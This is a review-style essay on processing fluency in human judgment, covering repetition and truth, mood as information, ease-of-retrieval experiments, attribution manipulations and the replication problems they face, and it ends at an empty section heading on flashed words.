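# Discounting and Correcting Fluency Effects: Source Attribution, Warnings, Accuracy Prompts and Expertise

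## Ease of processing as evidence in judgment

Processing fluency is the experienced ease of a mental operation such as reading a sentence, recognising a face or recalling a name. Psychologists call the opposite experience disfluency. Experiments since the 1970s have linked this ease to judgments that seem to have little to do with it. People tend to rate repeated statements as truer, easily recalled events as more frequent and easily perceived pictures as prettier. But when people attribute the ease to a cause irrelevant to the question, such as the ink on the page, its effect on their judgment can shrink, disappear or even reverse.

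Information can be easy to process for many reasons. Sharp print makes a sentence easy to see (perceptual fluency), a predictable context makes a word easy to understand (conceptual fluency), and having many examples in memory makes them easy to recall (ease of retrieval). Schwarz (2004), in *Metacognitive Experiences in Consumer Judgment and Decision Making*, points out that different sources of fluency produce similar experiences. A reader who finds a sentence easy therefore cannot tell from the feeling alone whether the ease comes from the print, the wording or an earlier encounter with the same claim.

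### Same content, different ease

Repetition is the best-studied way to make a statement easier to process without changing it. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes the classic experiment, which Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino published in 1977. Participants heard forty statements, some true (lithium is the lightest of all metals) and some false (the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947), and rated each from 1, definitely false, to 7, definitely true. In a later session they rated twenty of these statements again, along with twenty new ones, and gave the repeated statements higher truth ratings. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) finds a small effect across 182 studies.

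A repeated statement is easier to process, but the listener may also remember hearing it before and take that as confirmation. Participants judge repeated statements to be truer even when they don't recognise them, which suggests that ease explains part of the effect. A cleaner test varies ease without repeating the statements.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, used colour to test whether people judge statements true more often when they are easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some appeared in blue or red, which stand out well against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which stand out less. Participants judged the less visible statements true at chance level and the highly visible ones true significantly more often than chance. Colour has no bearing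 on whether such a statement is true, so ease of reading looked like the natural explanation.

That result has not held up well. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, varied colour contrast in two online studies. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so contrast did affect processing, but it did not affect how true the statements seemed. After pooling these studies with the published ones, they conclude that the colour effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought. The colour experiment is still the simplest illustration of the idea, but the evidence for an effect of repetition is much stronger.

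### Feelings as information: the weather study

According to feelings-as-information theory, ease can affect judgments of truth because people use a current feeling as evidence about whatever they are judging, unless something calls its relevance into question. The theory began with mood and was later extended to ease. Schwarz and Clore reported its founding experiments in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983) and later described the experimental setup in *Mood as Information* (2003).

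In the better-known experiment, interviewers who pretended to be calling from out of town phoned 84 students at the University of Illinois and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. They made some calls on the first two sunny spring days after a long grey spell, and others several days into a new stretch of low cloud and rain. At the start of the call, they either did not mention the weather, asked in passing how it was "down there", or said they were interested in how weather affects mood. Students reported less satisfaction on rainy days than on sunny ones when the interviewer did not mention the weather, but not when the interviewer brought it up.

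If a rainy day makes students judge their lives less favorably, but a remark about the weather removes the effect, then the students had been using their mood as evidence. The remark gives them an explanation of the mood that has nothing to do with their lives, so the mood no longer seems relevant to the judgment. Two other explanations of the rain's effect don't fit this result as well. Low mood might bring unhappy memories to mind, and students might then honestly report that their lives seemed worse. Or the bad feeling might spread by association to whatever topic came up. On either account, the remark should make little difference, because the rain is still falling and the same memories are still available.

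The other experiment took place in a laboratory and challenged the memory account more strongly. Schwarz and Clore asked 61 undergraduates to describe a happy or sad event in their lives in great detail, in a small, dark, soundproofed room. They told some participants that the room had made earlier students tense and depressed, others that it had made them elated, and a control group nothing. This was misattribution in the strict sense, because the experimenters led people to attribute a feeling to something that had not caused it. The sad participants had just spent many minutes on a sad memory, so sad material was certainly in their minds, but it had little effect on their life satisfaction when they could blame the room for their mood. The theory also predicts the opposite shift, augmentation, when someone feels sad in a room that supposedly cheers people up, since a feeling that persists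 despite the circumstances seems more informative. Schwarz and Clore reported that shift too.

In both experiments the manipulation worked only on bad moods, so the results are direct evidence only that people treated bad moods as information. Students phoned on sunny days did not rate their lives lower when reminded of the sunshine, as they should have if they had been relying on their good mood and then discounted it. Schwarz and Clore first took this difference to mean that unpleasant feelings prompt people to look for causes, but by 2003 they thought their original account of how moods direct attention was wrong.

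A bigger problem is that the weather effect may be much smaller than the 1983 study reported. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) compares the study with two very large surveys, an Australian one with 90,000 observations and an American one with a million respondents. Both found essentially no relation between the day's weather and life satisfaction, and the American survey also looked specifically at unseasonable days. The original difference was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, more than the gap of about 1.5 points that other research finds between the newly married and the newly widowed. Schwarz objected that the 1983 study was about misattributing mood and that the surveys had not measured mood. Simonsohn agrees that the null results do not refute the theory. Still, they make it hard to believe that ordinary rain changes people's view of their lives by anything like 1.7 points. With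 84 students spread over six combinations of weather and opening question, the study could easily have overestimated the effect. The logic of the design is still sound, but the case for the theory has to come from other experiments that use it.

### From ease to judgment in three steps

Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2013), in *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making*, treat ease of processing as a cue that people use in judgment. They build on psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which people infer what they cannot observe directly, such as distance or intelligence, from cues that they can. Each cue has a validity (how well it tracks the thing being judged) and a weight (how much the person relies on it), and the two need not match. Unkelbach and Greifeneder argue that ease can affect a judgment only if the person experiences it, attributes it to a relevant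 source and interprets it.

A person asked whether more English words have "r" as their first letter or their third will find it hard to recall words with "r" in third place, and will experience that difficulty. The person then attributes the difficulty to a cause. This may be the search through memory, in which case the difficulty could be informative about words, or a headache or a noisy room, in which case it could not. In one experiment, people stopped using the difficulty of recall when the experimenters attributed it to background music. Finally, the person has to decide whether a difficult search means that such words are rare or that his or her own vocabulary is poor. Participants in an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman judged the words to be rare, wrongly, since "r" is more common in third place than in first.

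Attributing ease to a source is different from interpreting it, because the same ease from the same source can support different conclusions. Mandler, Nakamura and Van Zandt showed people pairs of grey shapes, one of which they had seen before. People tended to pick the familiar shape when asked which they liked better. Other participants also tended to pick it when asked which was brighter, and so did those asked which was darker. How people interpreted the ease depended on the question. Feedback can also change the interpretation, and people can even learn from it to take ease as a sign that a statement is false.

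Schwarz adds that accepting one explanation tends to make people discount the others. Someone who struggles to list six outstanding new restaurants in Chicago might conclude that the city has few of them, that their own memory is bad, that they have little interest in restaurants, or that they are distracted. If they decide they are distracted, they no longer treat the difficulty as evidence about Chicago.

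Attempts to reduce the influence of ease can be grouped by where they act in the model. A teacher marking handwritten essays can serve as an example.

| Where the intervention acts | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | The difference in ease itself | Type out every essay in the same font before marking |
| Attribution | The cause to which the teacher assigns the ease | Point out that neat handwriting makes some essays easier to read |
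| Interpretation | What the ease seems to imply | Teach that, in this class, the easy reads are often the shallow essays |
| Finished judgment | The mark, after the teacher has formed it | Take a point off the neatly written essays |

Typing out the essays works even if the teacher knows nothing about the problem. Pointing out the handwriting works only if the teacher accepts it as the cause of the difficulty. Taking a point off requires an estimate of how much the handwriting affected the grade, which the teacher may be unable to make. A less direct approach is to give more weight to what the teacher knows about the subject. Unkelbach and Greifeneder treat a judgment as a weighted combination of all the cues available, so this reduces the influence of ease.

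### Why changes in ease matter more than its level

People seem to notice ease mainly when it differs from what came before or from what they expected. Researchers call this relative fluency. For example, people rarely notice how easily they recognise their own family at breakfast, but they would immediately notice a stranger at the table or a friend's face in a crowd of strangers.

Unkelbach and Greifeneder cite an experiment in which Dechêne and colleagues had people rate the truth of repeated and new statements. The repeated statements seemed truer when the two kinds were mixed in one list, but not when each list held only one kind, although the repeated statements were presumably just as easy to process in both cases. A second experiment found the same pattern for how much people liked Kanji characters. Expectations also matter. Whittlesea and Williams showed participants real words,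 pronounceable nonwords such as HENSION and awkward ones such as STOFWUS, and later asked which items they had seen earlier. Participants processed the real words most easily, but they most often mistakenly "recognised" the pronounceable nonwords. People expect real words to be easy, but when a nonword is easy they seem to look for an explanation and conclude that they have seen it before.

The evidence is again weaker for colour contrast. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke found that contrast affected truth judgments when it changed from one statement to the next. Aktepe and Heck designed their experiments around that finding but saw no effect of such changes. If relative fluency holds for repetition, as the mixed-list results suggest, then an intervention on experience only has to make the items equally easy to read, rather than make them all hard.

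### When ease is good evidence

None of this shows that relying on ease is foolish. Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008), in *Fluency Heuristic*, found in four experiments that the ease of retrieving something from memory can serve as a proxy for real-world quantities. For truth, Reber and Unkelbach make the case with Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability that a statement is true given that it feels fluent:

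$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{fluent})=\frac{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{true})\,P(\text{true})}{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{true})\,P(\text{true})+P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{false})\,P(\text{false})}$$

They consider only statements a person has met before, and assume that the earlier encounter makes true and false statements equally fluent. The fluency terms then cancel, leaving $P(\text{true}\mid\text{fluent})=P(\text{true})$. If most of what people hear is true, most of what feels familiar is true, and someone who tends to believe it will be right more often than chance. Suppose 90% of the familiar statements are true and the person accepts 60% of them, close to the rate in one experiment. The person is then right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). If none of the statements were true, the person would be right 40% of the time.

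Because the fluency terms cancel, ease in this argument only marks statements as ones a person has already met. It doesn't help separate the true ones from the false ones, so its value as evidence depends on the base rate of true statements. Ease could help distinguish them if true statements were more fluent than false ones, and Reber and Unkelbach suggest two reasons why they might be. The Great Pyramid has one correct height and any number of wrong ones, so the correct figure should come up more often. True statements also fit together better, which makes them easier to process. *Truth feels easy* (Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues, 2021) tested part of this in five experiments with 712 participants. People found true statements easier to read than false ones only when they knew which were which. Ease seems to track what a person already believes, so it helps only as far as those beliefs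 are correct.

So the error is relying on incidental ease, meaning ease that comes from something unrelated to the question. An essay may be easy to read because its argument is clear or because its author has neat handwriting, but only the clear argument should count towards the mark. A teacher who suspects that the handwriting has influenced the mark can end up in one of three positions.

*Discounting* means giving a feeling less weight as evidence because another cause could explain it. For example, a teacher about to give a neatly handwritten essay 8 out of 10 realizes that the handwriting could be making it seem clearer. The teacher then trusts that impression a little less and gives the essay a 7, the grade a typed copy would have received.

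*Over-correction* means discounting by more than the irrelevant cause contributed, which biases the judgment in the opposite direction. The same teacher, anxious not to be swayed by nice handwriting, gives the essay a 6, lower than it deserves.

*Ignoring the cue* means leaving ease out of the judgment, whatever caused it. The teacher marks from a checklist of required points, which removes the effect of handwriting but also the effect of ease that came from clear prose.

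A researcher who varied only the handwriting could not distinguish accurate discounting from ignoring ease of reading altogether, since either would leave neat and messy essays with equal marks. The researcher would also have to vary the clarity of the prose and see whether the teacher still gave credit for clarity.

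## Experiments that attribute ease to an irrelevant cause

The weather study tested the role of attribution using mood. Testing it using ease is harder, because whatever makes examples easier to recall usually also changes which examples people recall, and how many. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, separated ease from the examples recalled, then gave participants a false explanation for the ease or difficulty they felt.

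### Six examples or twelve

The availability heuristic is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In the experiment psychologists cite most often for it, Tversky and Kahneman read participants a list of 19 famous men and 20 less famous women, and participants reported that it contained more men. The famous names may have felt easier to recall. But participants also recalled about 50% more of the famous names than of the others, so they may simply have judged by how many men and women they remembered. In that case, as the psychologist Shelley Taylor pointed out, the heuristic would be close to trivial, since people always judge by what comes to mind.

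Schwarz and colleagues separated the effects of ease and content by varying how many examples of their own assertive behavior they asked people to recall. In pretests, most people could easily describe eight or nine examples but struggled to get past ten. Someone who lists 12 therefore has plenty of evidence of being assertive, but also feels that such evidence is hard to find. People should rate themselves as more assertive after recalling 12 examples than after recalling 6 if they judge by content, and as less assertive if they judge by ease.

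In the first experiment, 40 women at a German university described 6 or 12 examples of their own assertive or unassertive behaviour, supposedly to help develop role-playing exercises for relaxation training. They then rated their own assertiveness on ten-point scales. Those who had described 6 assertive examples averaged 6.3, while those who had described 12 averaged 5.2. The pattern reversed for unassertive examples, with averages of 5.2 after 6 examples and 6.2 after 12. This crossover was not quite statistically significant (p = .07). A second experiment with 158 students at a teachers' college found a significant crossover, although the differences were only about half a point on a nine-point scale.

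The results could still reflect content if people run out of good examples and pad the list with weak ones. To check, Schwarz and colleagues had two judges rate the last two examples from five participants in each condition of the second experiment. The final examples on the long lists were at least as extreme as those on the short lists, and for unassertive behaviour they were more extreme. This goes against the padding explanation, though the sample was small.

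### Blaming the music

The third experiment added the attribution. Seventy-eight women did the same recall task while listening to meditation music through headphones. The experimenters told some that the music helped people remember times they had behaved assertively, and told others that it helped people remember times they had felt insecure. To make this convincing, they had participants rate the music beforehand and gave each a note saying that the music would play throughout the task.

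A woman who easily recalls six assertive episodes can credit the music if it supposedly brings back such memories, and she then learns little from the ease about how assertive she is. If the music supposedly brings back insecure memories, she has recalled her assertive moments in spite of it, and the ease should seem especially informative. A woman who struggles to list 12 assertive episodes can blame music that supposedly brings back insecure memories, but if the music was supposed to help, her difficulty seems to reflect a lack of assertiveness.

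The table shows participants' average ratings of their own assertiveness on a nine-point scale (higher means more assertive), grouped by whether the music could explain what they felt.

| Examples recalled | Music could not explain the ease or difficulty | Music could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 assertive | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| 12 assertive | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 6 unassertive | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 12 unassertive | 4.4 | 4.0 |

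When the music could not explain the feeling, the earlier pattern returned. Participants rated themselves as more assertive after 6 assertive examples than after 12, and as less assertive after 6 unassertive examples than after 12. When the music could explain the feeling, both differences reversed.

Schwarz and colleagues offer two explanations for this reversal. Participants who could no longer trust the feeling may have relied on the content instead, giving higher ratings after twelve assertive examples because twelve are more evidence than six. Alternatively, participants may have discounted recall that was easy for the wrong reason. If the music had brought the six assertive examples to mind, perhaps they were not typical and the woman was not so assertive.

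Reliance on content cannot explain everything in the right-hand column. Six assertive examples should suggest more assertiveness than six unassertive ones, yet participants who recalled the assertive examples rated themselves as less assertive (3.9 against 5.1). Discounting explains this result better. The result might even reflect over-correction, but the experiment cannot show this. Every participant heard some claim about the music, so there is no baseline for how people would have rated themselves if they had neither discounted the ease nor found it surprising.

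A simpler explanation is that what the experimenters said about the music may have influenced the ratings directly. The four groups told that it brought back assertive memories averaged 3.9 overall (3.9, 4.5, 3.1 and 4.0), while the four told that it brought back insecure memories averaged 5.0 (5.6, 4.8, 5.1 and 4.4). Because of how the design pairs the claims with the tasks, this difference is arithmetically the same as the three-way interaction that the attribution finding is based on.

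The attribution of ease predicts such a difference, but so does a cruder process in which participants blamed the music for any insecure thoughts they had, or credited it with any confident ones, however many examples they had recalled. This would resemble the way sad participants in the 1983 laboratory study blamed the room. Participants would still be discounting, but they would be discounting feelings or memories in general rather than ease.

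### How strong is the music result?

The interaction is fairly strong for such a small study (p of about .003), but the comparisons needed to interpret it are much weaker. Each average comes from 9 or 10 women. Schwarz and colleagues compared five pairs of averages using one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. Only one of the five differences reached the usual 5% threshold, and none would have with two-tailed tests.

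The manipulation check is a bigger worry. In the first two experiments, participants rated 12 examples as clearly harder to recall than 6. In the music experiment, the average difficulty ratings were 6.7 for 12 examples and 5.9 for 6 on a nine-point scale, and the difference was not significant. If the women barely noticed that the longer task was harder, it is unclear what they were attributing to the music. Their difficulty ratings also had little relation to their self-ratings, whether or not the music could explain the difficulty.

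Schwarz and colleagues had already tried another way of making ease uninformative, without success. In their second experiment, they told some students that most earlier participants had found the task easy, and others that most had found it difficult. Students who struggle and hear that most others struggled should blame the task, while students who struggle with a supposedly easy task should suspect that they have few assertive episodes to recall. As predicted, the crossover was significant only among students whose experience contradicted what they had heard about others. But the important test is whether the crossover differed between those students and the rest, and that difference was far from significant.

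Schwarz and colleagues suggested that people may judge their own assertiveness by their feelings and aspirations, which would make other people's experience irrelevant. The information may also have drawn more attention to the difficulty. Both are reasonable guesses, but they were made after the result was known. The failure does count against the idea that a request for 12 examples makes people feel they have fallen short of a standard most others can meet. If that were so, explicit information about others should have mattered a great deal.

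### Judging one's own memory

Information about other people did seem to help in a later study of a different judgment. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) asked 142 students at the University of Michigan whether there were large parts of their childhood after the age of five that they could not remember. Some students first recalled 4 childhood events, and others 12. The 4-event group listed another 8 after answering the question, so the experimenters could exclude the few students who could not produce 12. This ensured that differences between the groups could not come from some students having less to recall.

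Of the students who had recalled 4 events, 19% said they could not remember large parts of their childhood, compared with 46% of those who had recalled 12. Students who answered before recalling anything fell in between, at 37%. So ease seems to have improved students' opinion of their memory, and difficulty to have lowered it. The assertiveness experiments had no such baseline, so they could not separate the two effects.

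Before listing their 12 events, another group heard that most people find childhood events difficult to recall. In this group, 27% reported large gaps. The attribution account predicts this drop from 46%, but the numbers of students were small (7 of 26, compared with 13 of 28). The difference was significant when Winkielman and colleagues compared only "yes" with "no" answers (p < .04), but not when they grouped "unsure" answers with "no" answers (p < .12).

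The 1998 paper describes the influence of difficulty as attenuated, while Winkielman and Schwarz (2001), in *How pleasant was your childhood*, describe it as eliminated. The students who were told that the task was difficult did not differ significantly from those who had recalled only 4 events, but with 20 to 30 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable remaining influence. There was no sign of the reversal that the music had produced.

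Among students told that most people find the task *easy*, 44% reported large gaps in their childhood memories, about the same as with no information, although the remark should have made their own difficulty more alarming. Winkielman and colleagues suspect that people already expect to recall a dozen childhood events easily, so they learned nothing new from being told so. Raghubir and Menon (2005) argue that even a surprising difficulty stops being informative once people can attribute it to the task.

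### When the explanation comes too late

If an explanation can stop people from relying on ease, its timing matters. To study this, Menon and Raghubir (2003), in *Ease-of-Retrieval as an Automatic Input in Judgments*, showed students an advertisement for a personal computer from Micron, a brand that 89% of the first sample had never heard of, and then asked them to recall some of the computer's features. Everyone saw the same advertisement and so had the same information about the product. In the first study, with 133 students, those asked to recall two features were more willing to recommend the computer than those asked to recall eight (4.33 against 3.27 on a seven-point scale).

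In the second study, 92 students first heard that other students had found the recall task either easy or difficult. Those who heard it was difficult favored the computer more after recalling eight features (6.26) than after recalling two (5.30). Those who heard it was easy favored it slightly more after recalling two, as in the first study, but the difference was not significant.

The third study, with 103 usable participants, varied when students heard about the task's difficulty. Some heard about it before they recalled the features, and others heard about it after recall but before they judged the computer. The fourth study, with 97 students, used a longer advertisement and asked students to recall 4 or 12 features. It always gave the explanation before recall, but some students received it while they were trying to concentrate on a magazine and an episode of the quiz show *The Weakest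 Link* was playing. The table shows how favourably students who heard that the task was difficult rated the computer.

| When students heard that the task was difficult | Few features recalled | Many features recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Before recall (third study) | 4.35 | 5.95 |
| After recall (third study) | 5.61 | 4.78 |
| Before recall, no distraction (fourth study) | 2.38 | 3.38 |
| Before recall, television on (fourth study) | 3.43 | 2.47 |

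The explanation reversed the effect of ease only when students got it before recalling anything and had attention to spare. Students who got it after recall judged the computer much as if they had heard nothing. Menon and Raghubir conclude that ease enters a judgment automatically, whereas discounting it takes effort. For the teacher marking essays, this would mean that a reminder about handwriting has to come before marking starts, and that a tired or distracted teacher may not benefit from it.

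Menon and Raghubir also mention the possibility that students who had already formed an opinion of the computer did not care enough about accuracy to revise it. If so, a late explanation might work when more is at stake in the judgment, and the limit would be due to motivation rather than to anything automatic about ease.

Among students who got the explanation before recall, much of the reversal unexpectedly came from those who had the easy task. In the third study, students who recalled two features rated the computer at 5.70 if they had heard that the task was easy and 4.35 if they had heard that it was difficult. These students had little difficulty to explain away, and if anything, finding a supposedly difficult task easy should have made them like the computer more.

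Menon and Raghubir suggest that these students inferred from the remark that the computer could not be very good, because others had struggled to remember its features. That is plausible, but if so, the remark both changed what people attributed their feelings to and gave them a reason to dislike the product. The experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the reversal.

The third study had about 13 students in each cell and the fourth had 16, so the averages are imprecise, and several key comparisons are significant only with one-tailed tests. Menon and Raghubir say they found similar timing results in another study, which used classical music as the supposed cause of the difficulty, but they do not report its data. The timing finding is important if true, and it needs a larger test.

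### Does ease carry the effect?

All these experiments assume that people respond differently after recalling few or many examples because one task feels easier. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) tested this assumption in a meta-analysis of 263 studies with 582 effect sizes. Participants judged such things as their own personality, politicians and health risks. In a consumer study by Novemsky and colleagues (2007), for example, participants imagined having to give reasons for choosing a product and then made a choice.

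Weingarten and Hutchinson separated conditions meant to repeat the original effect from conditions meant to weaken or reverse it. They also separated judgments directly about the recalled material, such as judgments of assertiveness after recalling assertive behaviour, from more remote ones. In the conditions meant to repeat the effect, the average correlation between the number of examples requested and direct judgments was .25, where a positive correlation means that judgments followed ease of recall. Published studies averaged .28 and unpublished ones .14, a clear sign of publication bias. Two methods of correcting for this bias gave average correlations of .19 and .16.

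To see how much of this effect ran through ease, they used studies that had also asked participants how easy the task felt. Let $X$ be the number of examples requested, $M$ the reported ease and $Y$ the judgment. The total effect then divides into an indirect part, $a \times b$, which goes through ease, and a direct part, $c'$, which does not:

$$r_{XY}=a\times b+c'$$

$$a=r_{XM},\qquad b=\frac{r_{MY}-r_{XY}\,r_{XM}}{1-r_{XM}^2},\qquad c'=\frac{r_{XY}-r_{MY}\,r_{XM}}{1-r_{XM}^2}$$

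Here $a$ is how strongly the task affects reported ease, and $b$ is how strongly ease predicts the judgment among people who had the same task. If ease explained the whole effect, the direct part, $c'$, would be near zero. Across 143 sets of correlations, the indirect and direct parts each averaged .11, so ease explained about half of the effect.

The other half cannot come from people counting their examples, because that would push judgments in the opposite direction. Weingarten and Hutchinson mention several possible explanations. People struggling to recall a twelfth time they were assertive may keep thinking of times they were unassertive. Easy recall may make people more confident in the examples they found. Asking about difficulty just before the judgment may also reveal to participants what the experimenter expects, though the results differed little depending on where that question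 was placed.

The even split is uncertain. People report ease imprecisely, which makes the indirect part look too small. But some people may find every task easy and also think well of themselves, which would make the indirect part look too large. When Weingarten and Hutchinson adjusted for plausible amounts of both, the indirect part shrank to a median of .05 and the direct part rose to .15. They still conclude that ease accounts for some of the effect, but rarely all of it.

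### What attribution changes

The meta-analysis includes 22 effect sizes for direct judgments from conditions that offered participants another cause for the ease or difficulty, such as music or an oddly shaped writing space. The average correlation in these conditions was −.25, compared with .14 in all the other conditions. In the published record, then, attribution manipulations reverse the influence of ease rather than just removing it, and the reversal is surprisingly large.

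If attribution works by making people distrust the feeling of ease, it should weaken the link between ease and judgment, and the indirect part should fall towards zero. Only 7 of the 22 effect sizes had the data needed to check this. In those, the indirect part was .07, hardly lower than the .10 found elsewhere. The direct part changed much more, from .03 to −.36.

Taken at face value, these estimates suggest that participants who heard about another cause kept relying on ease about as much as before, while something else strongly shifted their judgments in the opposite direction. They may have relied on the amount they had recalled, as in the content reading of the music experiment. Or they may have learned something from the explanation about the thing they were judging, as Menon and Raghubir suspected their students had. Seven effect sizes are too few to be conclusive, and the estimate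 for the indirect part is imprecise enough to be consistent with zero, but the best available test does not show the mechanism that the theory describes.

### Larger samples

Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a post on a blog about replicability in psychology, goes further and questions whether the basic effect exists at all. It reanalyses Weingarten and Hutchinson's data. Their correction for publication bias gave very small samples as much influence as large ones. Seven of the data points had fewer than ten participants, and six of those came from a single dissertation on children, whose 198 participants the meta-analysis had split into tiny groups. When the reanalysis weighted studies by sample size, the corrected effect fell to .01.

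The blog's own meta-analysis, which uses one main test from each published study, also estimates a corrected effect near zero. Of its 128 tests, 83% were significant, but the distribution of their p-values suggests that only about 8% would have been if researchers had published everything they ran.

Corrections of this kind depend on assumptions, and the correction that produces these near-zero estimates tends to underestimate real effects. Large replications are better evidence, and Replication Index cites two of the assertiveness experiment. *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics* (2019) tested seven well-known findings, including this one, on random samples of American adults. With 1,325 participants, it found no significant difference between recalling few and many examples (p = .25). A preregistered replication by Groncki and colleagues in 2021, with 659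 participants, also found no significant difference (p = .25). The correlations in these samples were about .03 and .05 in size. If the true correlation were .19, the larger of the corrected estimates, both replications would almost certainly have found a significant difference.

The basic effect is therefore probably very small or absent for assertiveness. This is a serious problem for the music experiment, because people cannot discount an influence that was never there. Neither replication tested the claim about the music, and what the experimenters said about it may well have affected the women's self-ratings. If it did, the simpler explanation, that participants attributed their thoughts in general to the music, is more plausible than one that depends on ease.

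Other judgments may be easier to influence, because people have firm views about how assertive they are but much less to go on when they judge an unfamiliar computer or the completeness of their childhood memories. Replication Index finds somewhat stronger evidence in a few studies of such judgments, including one in which people rated their memory of particular events as worse after recalling many facts about them. This makes the results of Winkielman and colleagues and of Menon and Raghubir more plausible than the original demonstration. But both used small groups, and showing that an explanation weakens an effect takes far more participants than showing that the effect exists.

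## When the cause of ease is obvious

The experimenters above told participants why a task might feel easy or hard, and that explanation alone may have changed their judgments. Some researchers have avoided this problem by using causes that people can recognise unaided, such as a famous name or a fading printer. But they then have to guess whether participants noticed the cause and attributed the ease or difficulty to it.

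### Famous surnames

Oppenheimer (2004), in *Spontaneous Discounting of Availability in Frequency Judgment Tasks*, asked people to judge how common various surnames are. People usually judge this by how easily a name comes to mind, which is sensible because we meet common names more often. But Clinton comes to mind easily because it was a president's name rather than because it is common. Participants tended to rate famous surnames such as Clinton as less common than ordinary ones such as Callaway, even though nobody had pointed out the effect of fame. A second experiment found that people also underestimate how common their own surname is. They know why it comes to mind more easily than any other name.

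People who rate a famous name as rarer than an ordinary one are doing more than ignoring how easily it comes to mind. Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, give the example of someone who installs a lawn sprinkler and finds the grass wet the next morning. The wet grass makes the owner more confident that the sprinkler worked. Learning that it rained overnight lowers that confidence, and may return it to its level before the owner saw the grass or push it below that level. Experiments on causal reasoning have found both outcomes. In the surname task, the first would mean judging Clinton as if it had never come to mind easily. If Clinton and Callaway are equally common, people who rate Clinton as rarer have over-corrected.

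There are simpler explanations, though. Someone asked how common the surname Clinton is may think of one politician and no neighbours or classmates, and conclude that there can't be many Clintons. That person would be judging by what came to mind rather than how easily it came. People may also underestimate how common their own name is because they like to think it is unusual. The British Psychological Society describes later research in which people rated their own first name as rarer than others did. Among those who had considered changing their name, the most common reason was wanting a rarer one.

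Oppenheimer's third experiment is harder to explain in these ways. The task was about how common different letters are, and it used people's own initials. Reminding people of another cause was enough to make them discount how easily a letter came to mind. A wish to be unusual should affect people with or without such a reminder.

Even so, people don't always discount fame. In Tversky and Kahneman's list of names, the men's fame was just as obvious, but it still misled participants. Perhaps people consider why a name comes to mind when they are asked about that name, but not when they are asked about a whole list.

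### Faint print

*Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) tests the same idea with badly printed text. Its first four experiments showed the usual penalty for text that is hard to read. The first replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives in graduate school application essays with the longest synonyms in a thesaurus. The second compared two translations of the same passage of Descartes, and the third simplified the abstract of a sociology dissertation. The fourth kept the wording the same, but half of the 51 students read the essay in an awkward italic font called Juice. The easier version got better ratings every time. In the font experiment, students rated the author's intelligence at 4.50 out of 7 in ordinary type and 4.04 in Juice.

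The evidence for this penalty is weaker than it looks. The paper reports all four results as significant, but its test statistics give standard p-values of about .09, .06, .05 and .10. The four results support one another because they point in the same direction, but we would also expect a run of results this close to the significance threshold if some less successful studies had gone unreported.

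For the fifth experiment, Oppenheimer waited until the department's printer ran low on toner and printed one of the application essays. Twenty-seven Stanford students read either this faint, streaky copy or a clean one. They decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, which together gave a score from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident admission). The faint copy averaged 2.0 and the clean copy −1.8. Students also rated the author as more intelligent when they read the faint copy (5.0 against 4.0).

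Oppenheimer's explanation is that the students recognised the toner as the reason the essay was hard to read, tried not to hold it against the applicant, and over-corrected. The result counts against the idea that hard-to-read print just annoys people and lowers every rating they give, because the faint copy should have annoyed them too. But the students may also have felt sorry for an applicant whose essay had printed badly, or read the faint copy more carefully. They weren't asked how hard the essay was to read or what they thought had made it hard.

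A sample of 27 students is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in admission scores runs from about 0.2 to 7.4 points, so the true effect could be almost zero or as large as half the scale. With 13 or 14 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.8 standard deviations to be significant, so any significant result would have looked large.

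It also looks too large next to the first experiment, where the average scores of the best and worst of six different essays were 4.9 points apart. It is hard to believe that a shortage of toner could raise one essay's score by 3.8 points.

Oppenheimer and Frank (2007), in *A rose in any other font would not smell as sweet*, repeated the test with more people and a different kind of judgment. Students rated from 1 to 9 how typical 60 items were of their categories, such as a robin as a bird or a unicycle as a vehicle. In one experiment, with 71 students, items in a small script-like font averaged 6.11 and items in ordinary type 6.26. In another, with 164 students, items in faint print averaged 6.27 and items in clean print 6.12. The script-like font again lowered ratings and the faint print again raised them, but by only 0.15 points each.

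The toner result is less secure than one would expect from a study with 164 participants. The paper reports a p-value of .01, but its test statistic, t(59) = 2.00, corresponds to .05. A bigger problem is that the test treats the 60 items, not the students, as its data points. If the group with the faint copies happened to include a few more generous raters, they would have rated every item higher, and the test would have counted this as 60 pieces of evidence about toner.

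The groups with clean copies show how easily that could happen. Both rated the same items in the same ordinary type, but one group averaged 6.26 and the other, in a separate experiment, averaged 6.12. Print quality can't explain this difference, which is almost as large as the effect of the toner.

Oppenheimer and Frank have better evidence for the penalty than for its reversal. In their last experiment, 39 students rated items twice, a week apart, once in each font. Ratings were 0.46 points higher in the clear font, and the difference was still significant when students were treated as the data points (p = .005). They did not run a version with faint toner, which was the obvious way to test whether the reversal is real.

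### A word flashed before a memory test

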